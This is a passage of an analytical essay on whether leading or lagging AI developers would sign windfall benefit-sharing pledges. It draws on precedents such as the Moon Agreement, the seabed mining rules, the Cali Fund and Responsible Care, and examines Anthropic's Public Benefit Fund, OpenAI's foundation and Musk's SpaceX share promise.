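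Bova and colleagues assume that the pledge takes effect only after every competitor has joined, which would avoid some of this sorting. If they all joined, outsiders would learn nothing about any one of them. Spence described a comparable outcome in which all workers buy the same education because employers assume the worst of anyone without it. The public would still be far better off than if only laggards signed, even though outsiders would learn more in that case, because the eventual winner would have signed too.

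Some people might draw the opposite conclusion and read a signature as a boast that enormous profits are coming, which O'Keefe and colleagues called the "Colossus Claim". They worried that some people would dismiss the claim as hype and that politicians would scrutinize signatories more closely. They thought investors, employees and competitors would learn little from a signature, because prominent technology entrepreneurs already said openly that AI might bring extreme gains, but they conceded that the public might be less careful.

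Investors would be unwise to treat signing as proof of strength, because laggards could easily copy it. For a laggard worth $20 billion with a 0.1% chance of winning, signing has an expected cost of $65 million, so the company would gain overall if the signature raised its market value by a third of 1%. If investors rewarded signatories for their apparent confidence, weak developers would rush to sign, and investors would soon have reason to stop rewarding signatories.

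Politicians may react to the apparent boast even if investors ignore it. O'Keefe and colleagues saw a risk that a government trying to capture the wealth from AI would single out signatories for nationalization. A laggard has little to fear from this, because it probably won't have a windfall to seize. A likely leader could reasonably see the extra attention as another drawback of signing.

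## Do the parties with least to lose sign first in other voluntary agreements?

In agreements to share wealth, the parties with the least to lose have often signed first, while those most likely to earn the wealth have held back. Other voluntary agreements follow this pattern less consistently. Some attracted large, prominent companies from the start, usually because joining changed little about their business or because they expected governments to act anyway.

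### Sharing the Moon and the seabed

The Moon Agreement, which opened for signature in December 1979, resembles a benefit-sharing pledge. It declares the Moon's natural resources "the common heritage of mankind" and commits its parties to set up international rules for mining them once mining becomes feasible. One aim of the rules would be to share the benefits fairly, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that had helped to explore the Moon, but the agreement doesn't specify a percentage.

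Saudi Arabia's withdrawal from the Moon Agreement in January 2024 left 17 parties: Armenia, Australia, Austria, Belgium, Chile, Kazakhstan, Kuwait, Lebanon, Mexico, Morocco, the Netherlands, Pakistan, Peru, the Philippines, Turkey, Uruguay and Venezuela. None of them had then put a satellite into orbit on its own rocket, though Kazakhstan leases the Baikonur launch site to Russia, and Austria, Belgium and the Netherlands belong to the European Space Agency. The United States, Russia and China, the only countries that had launched people into orbit, never signed. France and India signed but didn't ratify.

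This fits the critic's prediction, but most countries without a space programme also stayed out. Having little to lose wasn't enough to make them join, perhaps because they also had little to gain.

The refusals also weaken one argument for pledging early, which is that a promise to share distant proceeds looks cheap. Lunar mining was decades away at best in 1979, but the superpowers already knew that they were far ahead of everyone else and would end up paying. American opponents also feared that the agreement would hold up private mining, so cost may not have been the only reason for refusing.

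The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea attached a schedule of payments to the same principle. A company mining the deep seabed could choose a formula under which an international authority took a share of its net proceeds. The share rose from 35% to as much as 70%, depending on the mine's rate of return and how long it had been producing. The convention also capped output and required miners to sell their technology on request. The United States voted against it, and Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union abstained. The convention needed 60 ratifications to take effect, and nearly all of the first 60 came from developing countries.

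Governments rewrote the mining rules in 1994, just before the convention took effect. They dropped the payment schedule, the output cap and the compulsory technology sales, and gave industrial countries more power to block decisions. Germany joined that year, France, Japan and China in 1996, and Russia and Britain in 1997. The United States helped negotiate the changes but still hasn't joined.

Cheaper terms evidently helped persuade countries to join the convention, although its rules on navigation and fishing also gave them reasons to do so. The countries that could afford to mine had enough bargaining power to change the terms for everyone, and poorer countries lost much of what they had hoped to share.

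### The Cali Fund

Hardly any companies have paid into the Cali Fund, the most recent sharing agreement. The fund began operating in February 2025 to collect money from companies that make commercial use of genetic data from nature (UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office, *The Cali Fund launches in the margins of the resumed session*, 2025). Drug and cosmetics companies, for example, use this data to develop vaccines and skin creams. The fund asks them for 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue, but payment is voluntary.

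The Cali Fund had collected $7,085 by October 20, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). At the 0.1% rate, a single company with annual revenue of about $7 million would owe that much. EconoTimes' *Cali Fund Collects Just US$7,085 From Three Companies Since Launch* (2026) reports that three companies contributed.

The first contributor to the Cali Fund was a British start-up, TierraViva AI, which paid $1,000 in November 2025. Its chief executive, Paul Oldham, told Carbon Brief that the payment was an "ice-breaker" to encourage hesitant companies (*Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*). He wrote in a letter about the contribution that TierraViva, as a small company, was proud to be an early contributor and looked forward to making "additional and substantive contributions".

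The largest users have mostly stayed away from the Cali Fund. The vaccine maker Moderna agreed in principle to pay as long as payment remained voluntary, according to Mongabay's *New Cali Fund plans to make companies pay for benefiting from nature*. Given the fund's total, Moderna can't have paid more than about $6,000 since then, if it has paid anything. Sherrington and Healy (2026) reported in *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules of the UN’s Nature*, based on documents they had seen, that the drug industry's international federation has lobbied to weaken the fund's terms and called for a "radical rethink" of its rationale.

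A company with little to lose did pay first, but three contributors are too few to establish a pattern, and thousands of other small companies have paid nothing. The large companies also give reasons besides cost. Inf'OGM's *The Cali Fund, one year on* reported that they complain of unclear rules. This complaint may be justified, because paying into the fund doesn't necessarily protect a company from separate claims by individual countries. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, a draft decision from the October 2026 summit, keeps the suggested rates and leaves national laws on sharing benefits in force.

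The Cali Fund is a harder test of generosity than the Windfall Clause because a drug company can work out roughly what it would owe this year, whereas a developer that signs the Windfall Clause will probably never owe anything substantial. The fund's empty account therefore shows how companies respond when a voluntary payment is already due, which is closer to the position of an AI developer that has already won.

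### Why a good record of compliance can mislead

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that when members of a voluntary agreement keep their promises, as its supporters often point out, this may only show that they promised very little. They compared treaties to school orchestras, which may rehearse less and still make few mistakes because they have switched to easier pieces.

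They measured a treaty's "depth" by how much it requires states to change what they would otherwise have done. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to lower them. Each country gains more by cheating while the other complies if the agreed cut is deeper, and this temptation grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. A 5% cut holds if the other side retaliates against a cheater for two periods. With the figures they chose, even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

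Their historical evidence was mostly consistent with this. An American-Soviet arms agreement of the 1970s froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level, and the next agreement allowed nuclear arsenals to grow by half or more. The naval treaty that followed the First World War required far more, and cheating was widespread. The main exceptions were the deep arms cuts around the end of the Cold War, which had little enforcement. Downs and colleagues suspected that these cuts were shallower than they looked, because the Soviet system that had built the weapons was disappearing.

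By this measure, a laggard's benefit-sharing pledge is extremely shallow, even if it promises half of a windfall, because the laggard will probably never have to do anything differently. The laggard will also comply perfectly, but the public could not infer from this whether a winner would pay.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested a related idea on up to 133 members of the International Monetary Fund from 1967 to 1997. Members that accept Article VIII of its treaty promise not to restrict payments abroad for things such as imports. Signatories had restrictions in 26% of the yearly observations, compared with 76% for other members. This gap probably overstates the treaty's effect, because among countries that eventually signed, the proportion with restrictions had already fallen from 70% to 31% over roughly the four years before signing.

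The IMF generally urged countries to sign only after they had removed most or all of their restrictions, so the countries that signed were those with the least left to give up. Von Stein used a statistical model to allow for hidden differences between signatories and other countries, such as a government's commitment to open markets. She estimated that these differences accounted for between 31% and 95% of the treaty's apparent effect. In the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, signing lowered by 13 percentage points the chance that it would bring them back. After that, the effect almost disappeared.

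Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The constraining power of international treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract the countries most likely to comply and still change how they behave. They also objected to the statistical assumptions behind von Stein's model. When they matched signatories with similar countries, they found effects close to the large ones Beth Simmons had originally estimated. The treaty's effect on signatories remains in dispute, but both sides accept that signatories differed from other countries before they signed.

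Even if von Stein is right, Article VIII signatures were informative because countries usually had to change their policies before signing, whereas a developer can sign the Windfall Clause without changing anything.

### When the big companies join

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme shows almost the opposite pattern from the Moon Agreement. The main American trade association for chemical manufacturers created it in 1989, when the industry's reputation was still suffering from the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes covering more than 100 management practices, but one of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

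King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996 using the US government's records of toxic emissions. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. About 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

The members tended to be larger than other firms and more focused on chemicals. Surveyed business students were also more likely to recognize the members' names or brands. But members polluted more than comparable firms and tended to work in dirtier parts of the industry.

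Members afterwards improved more slowly than non-members relative to their sectors, while the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by only about 2. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, members' slower relative improvement was no longer statistically significant. They were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme made members worse, but more confident that it hadn't made them improve faster than non-members.

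The study has other weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. Firms also had to adopt the codes to stay in the trade association, so the 1990 membership list reflects who belonged to a powerful lobby as well as who wanted to join a safety programme. Still, the firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 were also larger and dirtier than those that stayed out.

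These results only partly support the critic's argument. Responsible Care suffered from adverse selection, but the firms that joined had a lot at stake. Dirty firms would have found high standards expensive to meet, but the programme they joined didn't enforce them. Since membership cost little in practice, who joined probably depended on the benefits, which were greatest for firms that were well known or had something to hide. If an AI pledge were equally hard to enforce, a well-known leading developer might sign before an obscure one that was behind.

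Some leaders may also have joined because they had the most to gain from a better reputation for the whole industry. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, named Dow and DuPont as examples and thought the programme would probably have collapsed without such companies. They tolerated members who did little because they had such a large stake in the industry's image.

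Expelling members who break the rules may prevent some of this adverse selection. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes using data on more than 4,000 American firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. Dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, and cleaner firms were more likely to join another. Only the programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members who didn't comply. With just four programmes to compare, they could only speculate that expulsions explained the difference. The chemical industry later moved towards stricter oversight. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied to the criticism by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with outside verification.

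DuPont is also the best-known example of a leading company supporting a costly international rule. It made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and aerosol gases that damage the ozone layer. In 1986, a year before governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, it supported international limits on CFCs. In early 1988 it refused a request from three US senators to stop making them, but a few weeks later, in March, it promised to do so.

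DuPont was giving up less than its market share suggests. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its sales, and it was working on substitutes to sell instead. An American environmental group had also sued to force limits that would have applied only in the United States, whereas a treaty would restrict DuPont's foreign competitors too. The protocol itself may also have required little. Downs and colleagues classed it as a shallow agreement and noted that most of the cuts in emissions came before countries ratified it.

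Gilead Sciences, then the leading maker of HIV drugs, was the first drug company to join the Medicines Patent Pool, in July 2011. This UN-backed body arranges licences for generic manufacturers to sell cheap versions of patented drugs in poorer countries. Gilead's licences excluded rich countries, where it earned most of its money, and many middle-income ones. It also collected royalties of 3% to 5% on many of the generic sales. Patients benefited from the agreement, but it mostly extended what Gilead was already doing, as the company had been licensing its main HIV drug to Indian manufacturers since 2006.

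Gilead kept its richest markets, DuPont expected to sell the replacements, and Responsible Care's members could set their own targets. None of them promised to hand over a large share of the profits that made them leaders, which a likely leader in AI would do by signing the Windfall Clause.

### What carries over to AI developers

AI developers know much less about their own positions than the superpowers did in 1979, or than chemical companies that could measure their own emissions. A developer can only guess its chance of earning a windfall, and a rival's next model may change that chance. This uncertainty should weaken the tendency for those with the least to lose to sign first, because developers decide whether to sign based on estimates of their odds that may be wrong.

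Suppose five developers each think they have a 20% chance of winning. Under the discounting published in the 2060 example, each would face an expected cost of about $13 billion, and a benefit large enough to persuade one of them to sign would persuade them all. But developers may be overconfident. If all five put their own chances at 40%, each would expect a cost of about $26 billion and they might all refuse to sign, even though their estimates can't all be right. An early pledge avoids the Moon Agreement's problem only if developers are unsure who is ahead and don't greatly overestimate their own chances.

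Inspection and expulsion, which seem to have worked for trade associations, would do little here. An inspector can catch a polluting chemical firm because it can break its promises every year, but an AI developer that never earns a windfall can't break a promise to share one. Small payments due well before a windfall would give inspectors something to check, but only at developers profitable enough to owe them. Stricter enforcement would mainly make it harder for a winner to avoid paying, so it might discourage likely leaders from signing.

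The seabed negotiations are a more direct warning. A benefit-sharing agreement achieves little unless the few developers likely to win join it. This gives them the same leverage that the industrial countries had in 1994. If they stay out until their lead is clear, they may be able to demand a much smaller pledged share as a condition of joining.

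## Which AI developers have promised to share, and were they ahead or behind?

No AI developer appears to have signed the Windfall Clause. Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX have offered to share in other ways, and Anthropic and OpenAI were leading or close to it when they made their largest commitments. This counts against the prediction that laggards sign while likely leaders hold back. The prediction about safety-branded developers fits the evidence better, because the largest new commitment came from Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution.

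### The clause that nobody signed

Pollard and Grantham-Philips reviewed AI companies' plans in October 2026 and found funds, grants and policy proposals. They described no contract that would let an outside body sue a developer for part of its windfall, although O'Keefe and colleagues had published that idea six years earlier.

This is a problem for the critic as well as for the clause's supporters. In the 2060 example, signing has an expected cost of $65 million for a laggard with a 0.1% chance of winning, and many small developers have even worse odds. If signing brought them even modest goodwill, some of them should have signed by now. Perhaps an obscure company gains almost nothing by promising to share a fortune nobody expects it to make, or perhaps nobody has ever offered it a contract. Most countries without a space programme also stayed out of the Moon Agreement, though they would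 have given up little by joining.

### Anthropic's founders and staff

Anthropic's seven co-founders said when they started the company in 2021 that each would give away 80% of their shares, according to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's prospectus. Anthropic had no product then, while OpenAI, the founders' previous employer, was already selling access to its GPT-3 language model. As the critic would expect, the founders were promising to share wealth that they would probably never have.

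The founders now have that fortune, at least on paper. *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) reports that their pledge still stood in June 2026, when the company was worth $965 billion. But Anthropic has warned investors that the promises are voluntary and that any founder can revoke them. The timing, size and recipients of the gifts will depend on each founder's circumstances, taxes and the market.

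Anthropic also issues new non-voting shares to match those its employees commit to charity, and about half of the staff take part. The scheme cost $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about 6% of Anthropic's operating expenses, so shareholders are already paying for this commitment.

Anthropic's public offering in November valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026). At that price, the roughly 20% of its shares that Anthropic expects to go to the public good are worth about $300 billion. The new Public Benefit Fund's initial 5% supplies about a quarter of that, and some of the rest depends on seven people still choosing to give it.

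### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced the fund on October 18, 2026, and made its first contribution subject to stockholders' approval. By November 19, when it filed its final prospectus, it had transferred 846,840,960 shares. The stockholders presumably approved, since the transfer went ahead, but 日本時事新聞 doesn't mention a vote. The shares were worth about $70.3 billion at the offering price of $83 each, which Anthropic (2026) confirmed when the sale closed. They equal 5% of the company's share count on June 30, so the offering diluted the stake slightly.

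The board may also add up to 2% of the company's shares each time its value rises by 50%. In the October announcement, Anthropic didn't say clearly whether it would measure each rise from the original baseline or from the previous step. If it measures from the baseline, a company worth ten times the baseline would have passed 18 steps, and the fund could hold 41% of it. If it measures from the previous step, the same company would have passed five, and the fund could hold 15%.

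The final prospectus clarified that the steps compound. The first step is at $124.50, 50% above the $83 offering price, and each later step is 50% above the one before.

| Share price | Multiple of the offering price | Largest stake the fund could hold | Value of that stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83 | 1 | 5% | $70 billion |
| $124.50 | 1.5 | 7% | $148 billion |
| $186.75 | 2.25 | 9% | $285 billion |
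| $280 | 3.4 | 11% | $522 billion |
| $420 | 5.1 | 13% | $925 billion |
| $630 | 7.6 | 15% | $1.6 trillion |
| $830 | 10 | 15% | $2.1 trillion |

These figures assume that the board always adds the full 2%, that the fund gives nothing away in the meantime, and that the number of shares stays at its June level.

A contribution requires the share price to close above the step on at least 90 of the latest 120 trading days and to average above it over the ten trading days before the contribution, so a brief jump isn't enough. The earliest possible addition is therefore in spring 2027. Even then, the board can add less than 2%, or nothing.

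Anthropic compared the arrangement to executive pay. Technology companies often give chief executives more stock as the company's value rises, and Anthropic says it will direct such stock to the public instead. The fund would keep its original 5% if a developer did badly, but a winner could owe the public several times that share, at least morally. O'Keefe and colleagues had suggested nearly the reverse to attract likely leaders, with the strongest firms promising the smallest shares.

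In theory, Anthropic could even share more through the fund than the Windfall Clause would require. Suppose its annual profits reached 1% of world output, or about $1.26 trillion, and investors valued the company at 20 times its profits. It would then be worth about $25 trillion, nearly 17 times its value at the offering. It would have passed six steps, so the fund could hold 17% of the company. Under the Windfall Clause, the same company would owe less than 1% of that year's profits. But that payment would be a legal debt, whereas everything above the fund's first 5% depends on the board.

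### When the fund costs shareholders anything

Shareholders don't lose anything merely because Anthropic has moved shares into the fund. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the shares are still inside Anthropic.

Suppose a company is worth $100 million and investors hold all 95 of its shares. The company then issues five more shares to a subsidiary it wholly owns. The investors still have a claim on the entire $100 million, because they own the company, which owns the subsidiary, and the subsidiary's only asset is those five shares. If the subsidiary later gives the shares to a charity, the charity owns 5% of the company and each investor's holding loses 5% of its value. The investors bear the cost only when the subsidiary makes the gift, which could be years after the transfer or never.

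The fund can give shares away, or sell them and spend the money on projects for the public. Shares it sells or gives to outsiders generally become ordinary voting shares. Anthropic has said it chose an LLC so that it could switch between forms of giving. Pollard and Grantham-Philips reported that this structure allows payments to individuals that a charity couldn't make. Anthropic has also ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations.

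Yet an LLC doesn't have to give anything away by a certain date. An American private foundation must distribute at least 5% of its endowment's value each year, which would be about $3.5 billion on the fund's initial stake. The fund has no such minimum and has to disclose less. Anthropic does have a modest tax incentive to get the shares to a public charity, because it can claim a deduction only once they arrive.

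Insiders will also decide where the money goes. The board controls payments until it approves a separate governance structure for the fund. Four managers then take over, initially the chief executive Dario Amodei, the president Daniela Amodei, their co-founder Jack Clark, and Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity. Shah also chairs Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted an outside distributor with the power to take a firm to court, and Anthropic hasn't announced anything similar.

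As soon as Anthropic announced the fund, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime AI sceptic, accused the company of trying to "curry public favor while still holding control". Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but said it was too abstract to judge and that he wouldn't get too excited before seeing evidence of what it was doing. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, saw mainly "an intention to do things in the future". All three spoke before Anthropic reported the transfer, but it only moved shares from one part of Anthropic to another, so Mittendorf's criticism still largely applies.

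The fund's eventual cost could therefore be anything from nothing to the full value of its shares. Giving away its whole initial stake would cost shareholders about $70 billion at the offering price. Even after adjusting for inflation, that is more than twice the $19.5 billion expected cost of the Windfall Clause to a likely leader in the 2060 example. The fund also doesn't depend on a windfall, so Anthropic could pay out this money even if a rival wins, though outsiders can't yet tell whether it will.

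### OpenAI's foundation and its Public Wealth Fund

OpenAI has set aside a much larger fraction of its stock for a nonprofit, but under much more pressure. When the company restructured in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, which controls it, received about 26% of the shares, then worth roughly $130 billion. The foundation can receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

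OpenAI was among the leaders by then, and its ChatGPT was the most widely used chatbot in the world. But the foundation's stake is weak evidence of whether a likely leader would volunteer to share. OpenAI began as a charity and couldn't simply hand the charity's assets to investors, so it had to negotiate the restructuring with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In return for its shares, the foundation also gave up its valuable claim to any profits above OpenAI's former cap on investors' returns.

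The foundation has been slow to turn its stake into grants. Its $1 billion commitment in 2026 was less than 1% of the stake's value in October 2025.

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund", which would own a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies. According to Pollard and Grantham-Philips, the fund could pay its returns directly to people, including those with no investments of their own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also talked to Republican and Democratic lawmakers about giving the public equity in AI companies.

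OpenAI owes nothing under the proposal unless someone sets up the fund, so the proposal isn't a benefit-sharing pledge. If a government set up the fund and required every developer to contribute, leading developers couldn't refuse to join, and the scheme would avoid adverse selection. It would also make OpenAI's competitors pay. DuPont had a similar reason to favour a treaty on CFCs. Meanwhile, OpenAI can gain goodwill from the proposal without giving anything up, so we can't tell from the proposal alone whether the company would accept a sacrifice that its rivals didn't share.

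### Musk's promise and the developers that have made none

Musk promised to give one share of SpaceX "to every kid in America" in 2027, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). He made the promise the day after Anthropic announced its fund. SpaceX has owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026.

The United States has about 73 million children, so the gift would cost about $7.3 billion for every $100 of SpaceX's share price. Musk alone will pay if the shares come from his own holdings, but all SpaceX shareholders will pay if the company issues new ones.

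xAI is behind its main competitors, so a laggard did make a promise, but not for the reason that the critic gives. SpaceX also has a large business in rockets and satellites, and its shares would still be worth something if xAI lost the race. The gift would also come due within about a year, whoever wins.

Google, Meta, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer DeepSeek don't appear to have made any comparable promise about their profits from AI. DeepSeek and Mistral let anyone download some of their models for free, which shares the technology but not the earnings. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, and his wife, Priscilla Chan, said in 2015 that they would give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lifetimes, through an LLC. That promise could direct much of any fortune they make from AI to public causes, but they made it long before the current race and it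 covers only their own shares.

### Did the leaders hold back?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both set aside a fixed percentage of their stock, and neither was a laggard when it did so.

| Commitment | Date | Developer's position at the time | Safety-branded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders: 80% of their shares | 2021 | Far behind | Yes |
| OpenAI Foundation: about 26% of OpenAI | October 2025 | At or near the front | Partly |
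| Anthropic's fund: 5%, possibly more later | October 2026 | At or near the front | Yes |
| Musk: one SpaceX share per American child | October 2026 | Behind | No |

Anthropic wasn't clearly ahead of OpenAI when it announced the fund in October. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company had struggled in the third quarter relative to OpenAI and others, partly because users disliked several of its models. Its revenue still grew by 45% that quarter, to $16.8 billion, but this was slow for Anthropic. Mowshowitz thought growth had probably picked up again in the following quarter.

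One weak quarter hardly makes a company a laggard, especially if investors value it at close to $1 trillion. The quality of a developer's public models is also an imperfect guide to its odds of winning, because developers have stronger unreleased models and a windfall would depend on computing power, customers and money as well. Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. He inferred from its filing that Anthropic believes it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own AI research. Even so, its odds of a windfall must be among the best in the industry.

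Anthropic's fund is therefore the clearest exception to the prediction that signatories lag. The founders' promise fits the prediction well, because they made it when the company was new and had poor odds. The evidence from developers that have promised nothing is mixed. Google is also near the front, so the critic would expect it not to promise. But Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek have weaker models than the leaders, and if the argument is right, laggards should be the keenest to sign.

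Eight developers are too few to show whether leaders are less likely to make commitments. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google count as the leaders, two of the three have made some kind of commitment, compared with one of the other five. That looks like the opposite of the critic's prediction, but if the three commitments had been distributed at random among the eight developers, at least two would have gone to leaders about 29% of the time. The count also gives equal weight to a legal settlement, a company fund and a billionaire's promise.

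The critic can also reply that Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk have offered stock, which doesn't test the argument where it is strongest. If the argument is right, being ahead or behind should affect a developer's willingness to promise a share of a windfall much more than its willingness to give away stock.

### Were they safety-branded?

Anthropic fits this half of the prediction better than any other developer. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's unusual corporate structure, on the first page, as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. Anthropic refused to give the American military unrestricted use of its models, and in June it called on AI companies to coordinate a way to pause development if people risked losing control of the technology.

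Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told Gamboa that the company was open about making choices that might conflict with its commercial interests, and that "people who like that really like us". She has described how this reputation attracts sympathetic staff and customers. A company with such supporters has a reason to announce a benefit fund whether it is winning or losing. Anthropic's record is consistent with this, since its founders made their promise when the company was far behind and it created the fund when it was near the front.

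Still, Anthropic's reputation for safety doesn't fully explain what the company does. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic's filing played down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, apparently to look more like a normal company to investors. If he is right, Anthropic was de-emphasizing its commitment to safety at about the time it announced the fund.

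OpenAI is harder to classify. Its founders set it up as a nonprofit to benefit humanity, and like Anthropic it is now a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a social good as well as profit. But it is known at least as much for its popular products as for caution. Musk's promise is a clear exception, because neither SpaceX nor xAI has a reputation for putting safety first.

Some critics think a developer's good intentions are irrelevant. Bella DeVaan, who studies how the very rich give at the Institute for Policy Studies, told Gamboa she doubted any AI company would set aside enough to support everyone affected by the technology. She wants governments to regulate AI companies more strictly and thinks the public should decide what the companies owe.

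Anthropic's fund shows that a likely leader will make a large public commitment, but not whether one without a safety brand would do the same. Google, the closest test case, seems to have promised nothing so far. It is near the front, has enormous profits from other businesses, and doesn't sell itself mainly on caution.

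## Do investors make a pledge expensive for laggards too?

One reply to the critic is that a pledge costs a laggard money long before any windfall, because investors pay less for its shares. People who buy stock in a young AI company usually care little about its current business, which may be tiny, and are paying for a small chance of enormous success. A pledge that takes effect only after such success reduces that payoff, so it could lower a struggling start-up's value by a larger fraction than a likely leader's.

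This reply holds for start-ups that have little else to sell, but not for a laggard inside a large, profitable company, which could make the same promise at little cost.

### Cost as a share of company value

Suppose a guaranteed windfall would be worth $2 trillion today, and three invented companies each pledge 10% of it. A winner would give up $200 billion. "Other value" in the table is what investors would pay for a company if it had no chance of a windfall.

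| Company | Odds of winning | Value of that chance | Other value | Expected cost of the pledge | Share of total value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 1% | $20 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | 9% |
| Leader | 30% | $600 billion | $300 billion | $60 billion | 7% |
| Diversified company | 1% | $20 billion | $1 trillion | $2 billion | 0.2% |

In dollars, the leader still loses 30 times as much as the start-up. But the start-up loses slightly more of its value. If *W* is the windfall's value today and *V* is the company's other value, the fraction lost is

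τ × *pW* / (*pW* + *V*)

The loss can't exceed τ, which is 10% here, and it approaches that limit when nearly all of a company's value comes from its chance of a windfall. That chance makes up 91% of the start-up's value, 67% of the leader's and 2% of the diversified company's.

The start-up loses a larger fraction than the leader only because its other value is so small. With $10 billion of other value instead of $2 billion, it would lose 6.7%, the same as the leader. A diversified leader with a 30% chance of winning and $3 trillion of other value would lose only 1.7%.

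The 9% figure is also close to the worst case. A start-up can make its investors very rich without earning 1% of world output, and under a windfall-only pledge it would then owe nothing. If only a quarter of the start-up's $20 billion came from the chance of a windfall, the pledge would cost $500 million, or 2.3% of its value. The $20 billion laggard in the 2060 example lost only a third of 1% for the same reason.

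Whether dollars or percentages matter depends on what a company gets for signing. If signing brought every company a flat $5 billion, the start-up and the diversified company would sign and the leader would refuse, as the critic predicts. If it brought each company 8% of its value, the leader would gain $72 billion and sign, the start-up would gain $1.8 billion and refuse, and the diversified company would still sign.

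Neither assumption is realistic for all three. A start-up worth $22 billion could hardly gain $5 billion in goodwill, and a company worth $1 trillion would be unlikely to gain $80 billion. But the reply holds only if the benefits grow roughly in line with company value, at least among companies that do little except AI.

The start-up also bears part of the cost sooner than the critic assumes. To raise $2 billion, it would normally sell about 8.3% of the company, but with the pledge it would have to sell 9.1%. A company that sells new shares every year or two therefore bears part of the cost as early as it gains the goodwill.

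A low cost evidently isn't enough to make a company sign a pledge, since Meta and Microsoft, the closest real examples of diversified laggards, don't seem to have signed one.

### When managers doubt their own prospects

The table assumes that everyone agrees on the odds. In practice, investors set the share price by their own estimate, and managers, who have seen the unreleased models, may have a different one.

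Suppose investors give the start-up a 1% chance but its managers privately put it at 0.2%. By the managers' estimate, the pledge costs $400 million, but the public, using investors' estimate, may credit them with a $2 billion sacrifice. Managers who privately put the chance at 3% would expect the pledge to cost $6 billion and would get the same credit. So among companies that look identical from outside, the pledge is cheapest for the managers with the least faith in their own company.

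In *Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions When Firms Have Information That Investors Do Not Have* (1984), Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf described a similar problem with selling stock. In one of their examples, a company must sell shares worth 100 to fund a project. Its existing assets are worth either 150, in which case the project adds 20, or 50, in which case it adds 10. The managers know which is true, but investors consider the two equally likely and value the company at 115, including the project.

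Selling at that price would leave the stronger company's existing shareholders with about 144, less than the 150 they would have without the project, so its managers pass up a good investment. Only the weaker company sells, and investors who understand this will pay less for shares in any company that offers them.

A pledge resembles a sale of overpriced stock, except that the company receives goodwill instead of cash. When a company whose managers doubt it will win raises money, the lower share price hurts it only slightly. If the start-up sold $2 billion of new stock just after signing, the pledge's cost to existing shareholders would rise from $400 million to about $424 million by the managers' estimate. A founder about to sell her own shares would care more, because she would get 9% less for them.

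Investors may also take the pledge as a sign that the start-up is less likely to win. If they cut their estimate of its chance from 1% to 0.8%, the company's value would fall from $22 billion to $16.4 billion, a loss of about 25%. This could deter a start-up from signing even if its managers thought the pledge itself was cheap. The same cut would lower the diversified company's value by about 0.5%.

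### What directors may agree to

A separate question in company law is whether directors may give away this much of their shareholders' money. Delaware law governs many of the largest American companies, and under the business judgment rule its courts defer heavily to directors, even when the benefit of a decision is intangible or uncertain.

Delaware courts also expect a corporate gift to be "reasonable". O'Keefe and colleagues explain that judges use the limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, 10% of a year's taxable income, as a guide. In the only Delaware case the researchers found on the size of a gift, the court approved a settlement that included donations to a museum. The parties disagreed about whether the gift was 7% of the company's net income or at least 15%, and the court didn't decide. No American court had struck down a company's gift in the handful of modern challenges.

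A windfall payment could exceed the 10% guide, so O'Keefe and colleagues rely on the pledge's low expected cost at signing. They compare the pledge to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, the year investors valued the company at $100 million. He eventually made more than $5.3 billion from those options before tax.

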